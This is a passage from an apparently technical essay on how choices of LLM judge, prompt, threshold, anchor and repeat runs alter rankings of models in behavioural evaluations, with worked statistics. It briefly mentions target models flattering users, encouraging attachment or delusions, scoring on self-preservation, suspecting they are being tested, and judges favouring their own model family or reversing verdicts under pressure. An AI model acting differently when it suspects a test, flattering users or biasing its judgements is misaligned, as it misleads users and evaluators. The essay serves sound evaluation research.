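A ranking can therefore survive a change of judge even when other conclusions from the same scores don't. The ratio between the highest and lowest models' scores also changed, from 7.1 with the Claude judge to 2.4 with the GPT judge, although the gap in points was similar (about 0.85 and 0.96). Adding the same amount to two scores brings their ratio closer to 1, so a claim that one model is "seven times worse" depends heavily on the judge's baseline. So does a rate based on a fixed threshold. If every score of at least 1 counted as encouragement, the rate would be 48% of turns with the Claude judge and 91% with the GPT judge.

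The stable order could still partly reflect how the conversations were produced. Both judges read the same transcripts, so a model with an unlucky set of conversations would look bad to both. Claude Sonnet 4 also played the user in every conversation, and changing the judge can't show whether it pressed some targets harder than others.

### When a judge's errors reorder models

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that decides whether a transcript contains a behaviour. The hit rate is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

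observed rate = true rate × hit rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose models A and B have true rates of 20% and 26%. The table shows what three judges would report with unlimited transcripts.

| Judge | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 20% | 26% |
| 90% hits and 10% false alarms for both models | 26% | 30.8% |
| As above, but 18% false alarms for A | 32.4% | 30.8% |

If the hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same for every model, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that factor is 0.8, so a gap of 6 points becomes 4.8. The order stays the same as long as the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, but detecting the smaller gap takes a larger sample. Miller's formula gives about 1,400 rollouts per model for an 80% chance of detecting it, instead of 770.

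The order changes only when the judge's errors differ between models. In this example, it changes if the judge's false-alarm rate is above 16% for A but stays at 10% for B.

The models' style could easily cause such a difference. A judge that checks for flattery might count a warm tone as flattery, and so wrongly flag a warm but honest model more often than a blunt one. Similarly, a judge that checks whether models encourage emotional attachment would wrongly flag an empathetic model more often if it counted empathy as encouragement.

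Missed cases distort this ranking less than false alarms do, because most of the transcripts don't contain the behaviour. With false alarms at 10% for both models, the judge's hit rate on B would have to fall from 90% to about 71% before B appeared better than A. For rare behaviours, small differences in the false-alarm rate matter. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 4%, with 90% hits and 1% false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate for the first model to 3% reverses the order, even though the judge is still right about 97% of the time on that model's transcripts.

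This also explains how judges can agree on most transcripts and still produce different rankings. Overall agreement can be the same whether the disagreements are spread evenly over the models or concentrated in a few. A researcher who replaces a judge should therefore report the agreement and the direction of the disagreements separately for each target model.

If people label a sample of each model's transcripts, one can estimate both error rates and recover the true rate:

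true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For A with the third judge, this gives (32.4 − 18)/(90 − 18), which is 20%. The correction only helps if evaluators estimate the error rates separately, and fairly precisely, for each model. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 18% with 80% power takes about 290 transcripts from each model that are labelled as not showing the behaviour. The labels also have to be reliable, which is hard to achieve for behaviours that people disagree about.

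### Judges that favour their own family

The best-known way for a judge's errors to differ between targets is leniency towards models from its own company. *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026 by Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, reports that judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. According to Han and Kim, twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026 in the analysis, and most favoured both their own responses and those of sibling models. The studies of medical consultations and machine translation discussed earlier also found that models ranked their own work higher than other judges did.

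Han and Kim's own results are less clear-cut. They measured how much more each judge favoured a company's systems than the voters did, and subtracted the average for the other companies. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a value of 0.10 is like winning an extra 10% of the comparisons. The last two columns show the same calculation for Anthropic's and Google's systems with every judge, using the published figures.

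| Judge | Its own company | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.04 | +0.36 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.19 | −0.14 | +0.19 |

Flash-Lite appears to favour Google strongly, by 0.19, but all three Claude judges favour Google almost as much, so only about 0.04 of that is peculiar to Flash-Lite. Noise in the human votes could produce the shared preference. Careless votes pull every system's win rate towards 50%, so a more consistent judge with the same preferences as the voters will give popular systems higher win rates than the voters do. Google's two systems were popular, ranking first and fourth with the voters.

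That explanation doesn't work for Opus and Sonnet, because the voters put the three Anthropic systems last. Both judges moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth, which looks more like a real preference for their own model family. But Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's systems twice as much as Opus did, and Haiku, another Claude model, marked them down. A judge's developer is therefore a poor guide to which systems it will favour. Haiku's preferences are much closer to Flash-Lite's than to those of the other Claude judges.

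CoMPASS shows no sign that either judge favours models from its own family. The GPT judge's scores exceeded the Claude judge's by about 0.56 points for the two Claude models, the smallest difference, and by 0.62 and 0.76 for the two GPT models. If either judge had been lenient with its own family, the difference should have been largest for Claude models and smallest for GPT models.

A more basic objection to much of the evidence is that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore measure quality with separate "gold" judgments, and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, propose comparing responses of nearly equal quality.

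A judge that got a question wrong may well not recognise the right answer, so a vote for its own wrong answer may just reflect confusion. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates confusion from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, it isn't favouring itself. When the researchers applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, half of the results lost statistical significance. On average, they attribute 90% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty.

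The control removed less of the effect for more capable models, at least in one family. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, in cases where a panel of other models preferred the competing answer.

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | After subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
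| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose almost at random. The largest made fewer mistakes, but more than half of them seem to be real self-preference. Judges in current evaluations are far more capable than these, so it would be wrong to assume that 90% of their apparent self-preference is also confusion. Self-preference may also depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on text they had actually written and found little or no self-preference where compliance with the instructions could be checked.

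A judge that misses every model's mistakes at the same rate shrinks the gaps between models, while one that favours its own family can reorder them. Even without favouritism, if sibling models tend to make the same mistakes as the judge, it will miss more of their mistakes than of other models', and the ranking will look as if the judge favoured its family.

### What a panel of judges can fix

The usual remedy is to use several judges and take a majority vote or an average. This works well when the judges' errors are independent. If three such judges are each wrong on 20% of transcripts, the majority is wrong on about 10%.

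Real judges make many of the same mistakes as each other. On comparisons where all three of their cheaper judges picked a winner, Han and Kim found that all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Some of these shared disagreements must come from careless votes, which make every good judge look wrong at once. When all twelve of Arena's judges chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, which could also reflect shared mistakes, careless votes or both.

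The design effect used earlier for related scenarios also applies to judges with correlated errors. Han and Kim cite a 2026 preprint by Guneet Kohli, in whose title nine judges amount to "two effective votes". This corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would equal at most 2.3 independent ones.

In Han and Kim's study, the ranking from the five judges' majority vote had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking. That is better than the typical judge (0.67) but worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone (0.89). A panel is therefore sensible for a team that doesn't know which judge to trust, because it protects against picking a judge like Luna. A team with enough human labels to identify a good judge may do better with that judge alone.

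Larger panels can agree closely with humans overall. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) has 66 models judge one another and reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments. But the 66 models probably differ widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the figure is weak evidence that the panel can correctly order two neighbouring frontier models.

A panel also can't remove a bias that all its members share. If every judge scores warmth as flattery, averaging their scores reduces noise but leaves that error in place. As with Petri's auditors, family preference cancels out only between the families represented on the panel.

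Excluding judges from a model's own family can make the ranking less reliable. Suppose CoMPASS had used only the GPT judge for Claude models and only the Claude judge for GPT models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have scored about 0.82 and GPT-5.3 about 0.40, so Claude would have looked twice as bad. Yet when both judges scored both models, each gave Claude the lower score. The reversal would come entirely from the GPT judge's tendency to give higher scores. An evaluator can avoid this by using judges from companies that have no model in the ranking and having every judge score every target. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can publish each judge's complete ranking next to the average, so that readers can see which pairs of models change places.

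## Keeping the judge and changing its settings

After choosing a single judge for all targets, a team still has to decide how many times to run it, how much to let it reason, how to word its instructions and how to turn its scores into a ranking. Each of these choices can change the ranking, even with the same judge and transcripts.

### Ten runs with nothing changed

Researchers who want repeatable verdicts usually fix the judge's model version and set its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested whether this works. Ten models answered the prompts from three benchmarks once, and four judges then assessed the saved answers ten times.

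On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and chose a winner or a tie. On MT-Bench, it gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the chance that two runs of the same judge give different verdicts on the same comparison. For MT-Bench, it is the chance that two runs rank two models differently on a first-turn question.

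| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% | 7.64 |

Gemini, the main judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. That rate would be 20% (9 of the 45 pairs of runs) if the verdicts split nine to one and 56% (25 of 45) if they split five to five, so many of these verdicts were fairly evenly split. Every judge had a rate of 34% to 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed, so the judges differed mainly in how many such comparisons they had.

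Ayyagari did not establish why the verdicts change. Earlier work suggests that cloud providers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly alters the arithmetic inside the model. Providers may also save answers and reuse them for repeated requests, which would make a judge look steadier than it is. Ayyagari took no steps to prevent this, so it could explain part of Haiku's steadiness.

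### From flipped verdicts to changed ranks

With Gemini as the judge, the top model and the sets of top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. Only closely ranked models swapped places. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, whose win rates on AlpacaEval were 39.6% and 39.3%, did so in four of the runs.

The noisier judges produced less consistent rankings. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs, depending on how ties are broken, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but its top five still differed in 36% to 56% of pairs because the models in fifth and sixth place were nearly level.

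The average Kendall's tau between two runs of the same judge on Arena-Hard ranged from 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 to 0.98 for Haiku. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.90 means that about two pairs changed order. The worst two runs of the noisiest judge had a tau of 0.69, which means that about seven pairs changed order.

Flipped verdicts mostly average out over many prompts. If a judge picks the tested model with probability p on some comparison, the variance of that verdict is p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the flip rate. The variance due to the judge is therefore half the flip rate. For Gemini on Arena-Hard that is about 0.025, which over 500 prompts gives a standard error of √(0.025/500), or 0.7 percentage points. The total standard error of a win rate near 50% from 500 prompts is 2.2 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from which prompts are in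 the benchmark.

Ayyagari reached the same conclusion by resampling the prompts 20,000 times for each of the nine pairs of models that were neighbours in the ranking, with one randomly chosen judge run per prompt. A pair counted as separated if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in at least 95% of the samples. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs failed this test on Arena-Hard and four failed on AlpacaEval. Averaging out the judge's noise changed neither number. For each judge and benchmark, that noise added at most one inseparable pair.

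Judge noise alone still left three or four of the nine Arena-Hard pairs undecided when the prompts stayed fixed. The choice of prompts already left most of these pairs undecided.

In a behavioural evaluation, the usual standard error already includes the judge's random errors, provided the judge scores each transcript once. Suppose the judge finds the behaviour in 20% of a model's 300 rollouts, and its repeated verdicts on the same transcript disagree 5% of the time. Scoring every transcript many more times would lower the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.1 percentage points, while another 300 rollouts would lower it to 1.6.

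### The next version of the same judge

Replacing the judge changed the order of the models more than rerunning the same judge did. The table shows tau between the judges' rankings, with the number of reversed pairs out of 45 in brackets.

| Judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 (3) | 0.87 (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 (8) | 0.96 (1) |
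| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 (13) | – |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 (5) | 0.91 (2) |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 (10) | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 (5) | – |

The last row matters most to a team that thinks it is using the same judge throughout. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed five pairs, about twice as many as repeating Sonnet 4.5 did on average. If a provider updates the judge halfway through a study, scores from before and after the update aren't comparable, and the team would have to rescore the earlier transcripts.

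The Arena-Hard results have a flaw that could have raised or lowered tau. Ayyagari limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of them, and judges may differ in how harshly they treat an unfinished answer. The limit barely affected AlpacaEval, where the judges agreed more. Unfinished answers may therefore have caused some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard, but the two benchmarks also use different prompts, which could explain the gap too.

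Ayyagari also listed 15 expectations about which of two models would rank higher, based mostly on developers' own product tiers and public leaderboards. Gemini's judgements matched 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. One that did not was that Gemini 2.5 Pro would beat Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Gemini was the only judge that put itself ahead, and all three Claude judges disagreed. This could be self-preference or another effect of the unfinished answers.

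Requiring every run of every judge to give the same ordering is a strict test. If we instead take each judge's verdict to be the model that wins in most of that judge's runs, ten of the 15 orderings hold.

### Checking Bloom's judge against people

None of these results show whether a judge is right. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured one position. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without position bias would have picked the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini's was 12.5 points away.

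To compare Bloom's judge with people, Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had a range of models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.75). They found gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini less suitable as judges.

With only 40 transcripts, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.74 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet. The correlation also depends on which transcripts are used. Gupta and colleagues chose theirs to cover the whole range of scores, and ranking a blatant case above a harmless one is easier than ranking two borderline cases. The correlation would probably be lower for a suite in which most conversations are borderline.

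The check provides little evidence about model rankings. It used 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours, or three or four per behaviour, spread over several target models. That is too few to show whether the judge is harsher on one model than on another, which is the kind of error that changes rankings.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports a similar check for its ten-model comparison. A majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the reviewed cases (Cohen's kappa 0.667), which is good agreement for such contested behaviours. But because this figure is pooled, it can't show whether the disagreements were spread evenly across the ten models.

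Gupta and colleagues also measured repeatability by having each judge score 50 transcripts from each of three evaluations five times. They varied the prompt slightly to stop the provider from returning saved answers. The Claude judges, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more on two of the evaluations, unfaithful reasoning and self-preservation, and varied most on transcripts with high average scores.

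This looks at odds with Ayyagari's results, in which two Claude judges were the noisiest, but the versions of Claude and the tasks were different. Bloom's judge looks for one described behaviour, whereas Ayyagari's judges rated an answer's quality or picked the better of two answers. A judge's steadiness on one task is therefore a poor guide to its steadiness on another, so a team needs to measure steadiness on its own transcripts.

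### Threshold or average

The average score and the elicitation rate can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model A scores 2 in 60% of rollouts and 8 in the other 40%, while model B always scores 6. B has the worse average, at 6 against A's 4.4, but A has the worse elicitation rate under Bloom's threshold of 7, at 40% against B's 0%.

The two measures are closely related. The average of a score from 1 to 10 is the sum of the shares that reach each of the ten possible thresholds:

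average = P(score ≥ 1) + P(score ≥ 2) + … + P(score ≥ 10)

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 40% | 100% |
| 7 or 8 | 40% | 0% |
| 9 or 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of all ten (average score) | 4.4 | 6.0 |

B leads at four thresholds and A at two. If one model's share were at least as high as the other's at every threshold and higher at some, it would also rank as worse on the average, and no threshold would rank it as better. Publishing the full distribution of scores would let readers check whether this holds for any pair of models.

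Which measure is better depends on the harm. If a score of 8 means the model encouraged a delusion and a 6 means it was a little too agreeable, most people would rather use B. But if the harm is a mild habit such as flattery, a user who encounters it in every conversation may be worse off with B.

Gupta and colleagues sorted the 40 transcripts into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10) scores, and found that the judge, Opus, agreed with the human scorers most consistently on the low and high ones. Because Gupta and colleagues often use thresholds, they care more about the judge's accuracy at the extremes than across the whole distribution. This pattern also favours using a threshold over an average, since an average gives full weight to the middle scores, where the judge is least reliable.

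A threshold is more fragile than an average, though, when a judge's scores all shift. Suppose a judge scores everything one point higher. The averages rise to 5.4 for A and 7 for B, and their order stays the same. But all of B's rollouts now reach 7, so its elicitation rate goes from 0% to 100%, while A's stays at 40%. The order by elicitation rate has reversed, although the judge treats both models identically. Shifts of this size do happen. In the first table, Gemini scored the same MT-Bench answers almost two points higher on average than Sonnet 4.6 did, and the two judges of emotional attachment also used their scale very differently.

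Random variation in the scores has a similar effect. Suppose the judge scores a quarter of each model's transcripts one point too high and another quarter one point too low. Neither model's average changes, and A's elicitation rate stays at 40% because its scores are far from the threshold. But B's rate rises from 0% to 25% because a quarter of its sixes become sevens. GPT-5 as a judge would therefore distort some models' rates more than others, depending on how many of their transcripts score near 7.

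Running the judge five times on each transcript helps only if the researcher averages the five scores before applying the threshold. Doing so brings B's rate back to nearly 0%, whereas calculating a rate for each run and averaging the rates leaves it at 25%.

Removing rollouts in which the target suspects a test, as Gupta and colleagues did for Sonnet 4.5, can also change a ranking. Suppose model C shows a behaviour in 14 of 100 rollouts and suspects a test in 30 others, while model D shows it in 17 of 100 and never suspects a test. Filtering raises C's rate from 14% to 20% (14 of 70), above D's 17%. Both rankings are defensible, but the filtered one compares the models only on rollouts in which they don't suspect a test.

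Pairwise judging involves a similar choice about whether to adjust win rates for answer length. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard does, because judges tend to favour long answers. By unadjusted win rate, all three of Ayyagari's judges with complete results put Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When Ayyagari used the same verdicts but counted only the prompts on which a model's answer was about as long as the reference answer, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 put Opus ahead.

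### Reasoning, answer format and instructions

The rankings agreed least in Bloom's series on evaluator reasoning, but that series didn't isolate the judge's effect. The repeated scores do isolate it, and GPT-5's scores varied more without extended reasoning. More reasoning should therefore make the ranking steadier when GPT-5 is the judge. It would make little difference with the Claude judges, whose scores barely varied.

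Steadier scores could still be biased. Norman and colleagues predicted that three judges built to reason at length would show little preference for either position (less than 5 points from half). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro met this prediction, at 3.8 points, while GPT-5.4 was at 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 at 9.4. These are different models, so the comparison can't show what happens when one judge reasons more.

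Too little reasoning can also stop a judge from giving a readable verdict. Ayyagari gave Gemini a budget of only 128 reasoning tokens, the minimum, to save money. In an early test that asked for the verdict at the end of a free-text explanation, about 24% of Gemini's responses had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Haiku's. Many of the failed responses had run past 4,000 tokens, apparently because Gemini had started to repeat itself.

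The problem nearly disappeared when the response had to follow a fixed data format with separate fields for the explanation and the verdict. Ayyagari used that format for the main results but never tried a larger reasoning budget, so Gemini might be steadier or less steady with its normal budget.

Missing verdicts can change a ranking if they are more common for some models than for others. Ayyagari didn't find them concentrated on particular prompts, but in a behavioural evaluation a judge might fail more often on long or disturbing transcripts, which some target models produce more than others. An evaluation should therefore report the number of missing verdicts per model alongside the rates.

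How much of the conversation the judge sees also matters. MT-Bench questions have two turns, and Ayyagari showed the judge the second question and answer without the first. An instruction such as "revise your previous answer" makes little sense on its own. Gemini's runs disagreed about which model was better on 7.5% of these second-turn comparisons, against 5.4% for first turns. The other three judges were also less consistent on second turns. A judge of behaviour that sees only the final exchange would have the same difficulty when a model corrects or repeats something it said earlier.

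The wording of the instructions can suit one judge better than another. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly revised Bloom's judging prompt in response to mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They acknowledge that this probably helps explain why those two came out best. A prompt tuned on GPT-5's mistakes might have changed the order of the judges.

The rubric's wording can also change the ranking, because it determines which cases count. Suppose model E gives unearned praise for a user's writing style in 40% of conversations and for a bad plan in another 5%. For model F, the figures are 20% and 15%. A rubric that counts any unearned praise gives E a rate of 45% and F a rate of 35%. One that counts only praise for bad plans gives E 5% and F 15%. The two rankings are opposite even if the judge applies both rubrics without error.

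Examples in the judge's prompt can have the same effect even when the written definition doesn't change. If the only sample transcript with a high score shows a model praising a bad plan, the judge may treat praise for style as too mild to count. To check for this, a team only has to score the saved transcripts again with different examples.

### The order of the answers and the reference opponent

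In pairwise judging, Ayyagari always put the reference answer first. If the judge favours the first answer, every model loses some wins, and models with more narrow wins lose more. Suppose model A beats the reference clearly on 35% of prompts and narrowly on 25%, while model B beats it clearly on 50% and narrowly on 5%. A leads by 60% to 55%, but if the judge gives every narrow case to the first answer, B leads by 50% to 35%.

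This probably didn't affect Ayyagari's ranking much. Norman and colleagues measured three of the four judges on MT-Bench and found them only 0.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 1.5 points (Sonnet 4.6) and 4.1 points (Haiku 4.5) from an even split.

The choice of reference model, known as the anchor, matters more. Comparing every pair of models requires many judgements, so benchmarks such as Arena-Hard compare each model only with the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts and compared each resulting ranking with one based on the same judge's comparisons of all 231 pairs of models.

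With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, with a tau of 0.96 against the full comparison. The worst was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a tau of 0.82. Gemma reversed 5 pairs and o3 reversed 21. Against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, the reported gap between the best and worst anchors is 0.19, but the published results for individual anchors imply a gap of 0.26 (0.58 to 0.32). Across all five judges, the gap ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 against the full comparison and from 0.18 to 0.31 against the human ranking.

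Replacing the judge had an effect of similar size. When the judges compared all pairs without an anchor, their tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. Many teams choose their judge carefully but use the benchmark's default anchor.

Very strong and very weak anchors do badly because most of their comparisons don't help rank the other models. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose to the anchor can't be used to tell which of them is better. If two models beat the anchor on 5% and 10% of prompts, their results can differ on at most 15% of them. In practice, the verdicts on two models differed on 45% of prompts with o3 as the anchor and on 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

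Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that if one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where they differ, a one-sided test needs 617 of those prompts to separate them with 80% power. Getting that many takes about 1,000 prompts in total with the best anchor and nearly 1,400 with o3, but the benchmark has 750.

Ayyagari's anchors were GPT-4 models from 2023, which the stronger candidates probably beat easily. A stronger anchor might therefore separate some of the neighbours that Ayyagari couldn't, even on the same prompts.

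Bloom scores each transcript by itself, so it has no anchor, meaning a fixed model that the others are compared with. A poorly chosen anchor would be a problem in a test that shows a judge two replies and asks which is more flattering. If the anchor hardly ever flattered, the judge would find almost every model more flattering than it, and the results would give little information about the models' order. A sensible anchor would show about as much of the behaviour as the models being ranked.

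### Arguing with the judge

A judge can also change its verdict if somebody questions it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each judge 100 pairs of answers. Asking the same question again changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. They then challenged each verdict by expressing doubt, claiming that outside experts disagreed, or giving arguments for one of the answers.

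In the first protocol, the challenge always favoured the answer that the judge had rejected. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% when the challenge appealed to experts. Tau between the rankings before and after the challenges was 0.50, and six of the eight entries changed position. Two of the eight were mixtures of answers from unidentified models, and the ranking changed less among the six named systems.

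In the second protocol, the challenge favoured one of the answers regardless of the judge's verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the ranking of the six named systems stayed the same (τ = 1), but with so few systems, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.60 to 1. When each type of challenge was considered separately, one of the 15 pairs of systems changed order for doubt and for experts (τ = 0.87 for each), and two pairs did for arguments (τ = 0.73).

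A little algebra accounts for most of the contrast. If a system wins a share w of its comparisons, and every verdict has the same probability q of being reversed, its new share is

w(1 − q) + (1 − w)q = q + (1 − 2q)w

The gap between any two systems is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2q. With 19.4% reversals, gaps shrink to about 61% of their size and the order stays the same. With 49%, they shrink to 2%, and the order depends on chance. With the 74% for appeals to experts, the factor is negative, so the ranking would reverse. The measured tau of 0.50 is higher than this formula predicts for 49%, presumably because clear verdicts survived more often. The judges reversed 75% of their verdicts on pairs where they had initially disagreed with each other, and 43% on the rest.

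In most evaluations, nobody challenges the judge's verdicts, so the drop to 0.50 is a risk when people review the results rather than during an ordinary run. A researcher who questions only the surprising verdicts, or only those that count against a favoured model, is applying something close to the first protocol to part of the data. Sending the same neutral request to reconsider for every transcript avoids this problem, and it changed nothing in Dutta and Moharir's experiment. They tested two older judges from one family, and newer ones may change their verdicts less readily.

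## How to test whether a ranking survives

Researchers usually test the effect of a new judge, conversation length or set of examples by comparing the rankings before and after the change. If two models have swapped places, this comparison can't show whether the change was responsible, because rerunning the evaluation unchanged might have swapped them too. To find out, researchers have to plan the test before seeing any results and collect enough data to measure how much the ranking varies when nothing is changed.

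### Planning the test

The first step is to list settings that another sensible team might have chosen, such as three conversation lengths or two sets of seed examples. Changing one setting at a time from a common baseline shows which one matters, but it misses effects that appear only in combination, such as a judge that is harsh on one model only in long conversations. Testing every judge with every combination of the other settings adds little work, since all the judges can score the same transcripts.

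The plan also has to specify the smallest gap that matters. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 100 wordings of each of 5,700 questions. With 570,000 answers per model, even tiny differences were statistically significant, so models in the middle of the table got separate ranks although their accuracies hardly differed. They propose testing whether a gap exceeds a margin, such as two percentage points, rather than zero. Deriving that margin from the results requires setting aside separate data.

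Every model is then tested in every setting. Within a setting, all models should get the same scenarios, because comparing them on the same scenarios removes some of the noise. Different settings can also share scenarios if only the conversation length or the judge changes, but not if the seed examples change, because new seed examples produce new scenarios.

The researcher should also run at least one setting twice from scratch, and check that the second run produces new responses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how finely LLM judges can separate models, and had each judge score every answer three times. At first, the service used to access the judges returned a saved copy of an earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats.

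### A reversal in one setting out of three

Suppose two models go through three settings, with 200 rollouts per model in each and separate scenarios for each model.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 35% | 42% | 39% |
| Model B | 32% | 36% | 30% | 32.7% |
| Gap (points) | 8 | −1 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Standard error of the gap | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
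| 95% interval for the gap | −1.4 to 17.4 | −10.4 to 8.4 | 2.7 to 21.3 | 0.9 to 11.7 |

Model A shows more of the behaviour in settings 1 and 3, and model B shows slightly more in setting 2. Before reading anything into that reversal, one should check whether the three gaps differ by more than chance. That is a test for a model-by-setting interaction, a change of setting that moves one model's score more than the other's. The statistic is

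χ² = Σ (d(k) − d̄)² / SE(k)²

where d(k) is the gap in setting k, SE(k) is its standard error and d̄ is the average gap. (If the standard errors differ, d̄ is a weighted average that gives the more precise gaps more weight.) Medical researchers use the same formula to check whether several trials of a treatment agree. Here the gaps differ from their average by 1.7, −7.3 and 5.7 points, and χ² is 3.9. If the true gap were the same in every setting, the statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of settings. That gives a p-value of 0.14.

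If A's true lead over B were 6.3 points in all three settings, B would rank above A in at least one of them about 25% of the time, so the data are compatible with a constant gap.

But the test doesn't prove the gap is constant. If the true gaps were exactly 8, −1 and 12 points, a test of this size would detect the interaction only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 500 rollouts per model in each setting.

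Testing the models on the same scenarios would also help. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5 across scenarios, the standard error of each gap would fall to 3.4 points, and the same gaps would give a χ² of 7.8 (p = 0.02). That would be good evidence that A's lead depends on the setting. But B's one-point lead in setting 2 could still easily be due to chance, so there would be evidence of an interaction but not of a reversal. An interaction can also arise when a setting lowers every model's rate and so narrows the gaps, as happened with the invented evaluator that drew out a quarter as much of the behaviour. To establish a reversal, A must be significantly ahead in one setting and B significantly ahead in another.

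The formula assumes that the gaps in different settings are independent, which isn't true when two judges score the same transcripts. In that case the researcher can calculate how much the gap between A's and B's scores changes from one judge to the other in each scenario, and test whether the average change is zero.

The average gap of 6.3 points has a z of 2.3 (p = 0.02), so A does show more of the behaviour on average over these three settings. The evidence that this holds for settings in general is much weaker. If the three settings are a sample from a larger population, the standard error has to be based on how much the gap varies between them. It is then 3.8 points, and with only three settings the p-value is 0.24.

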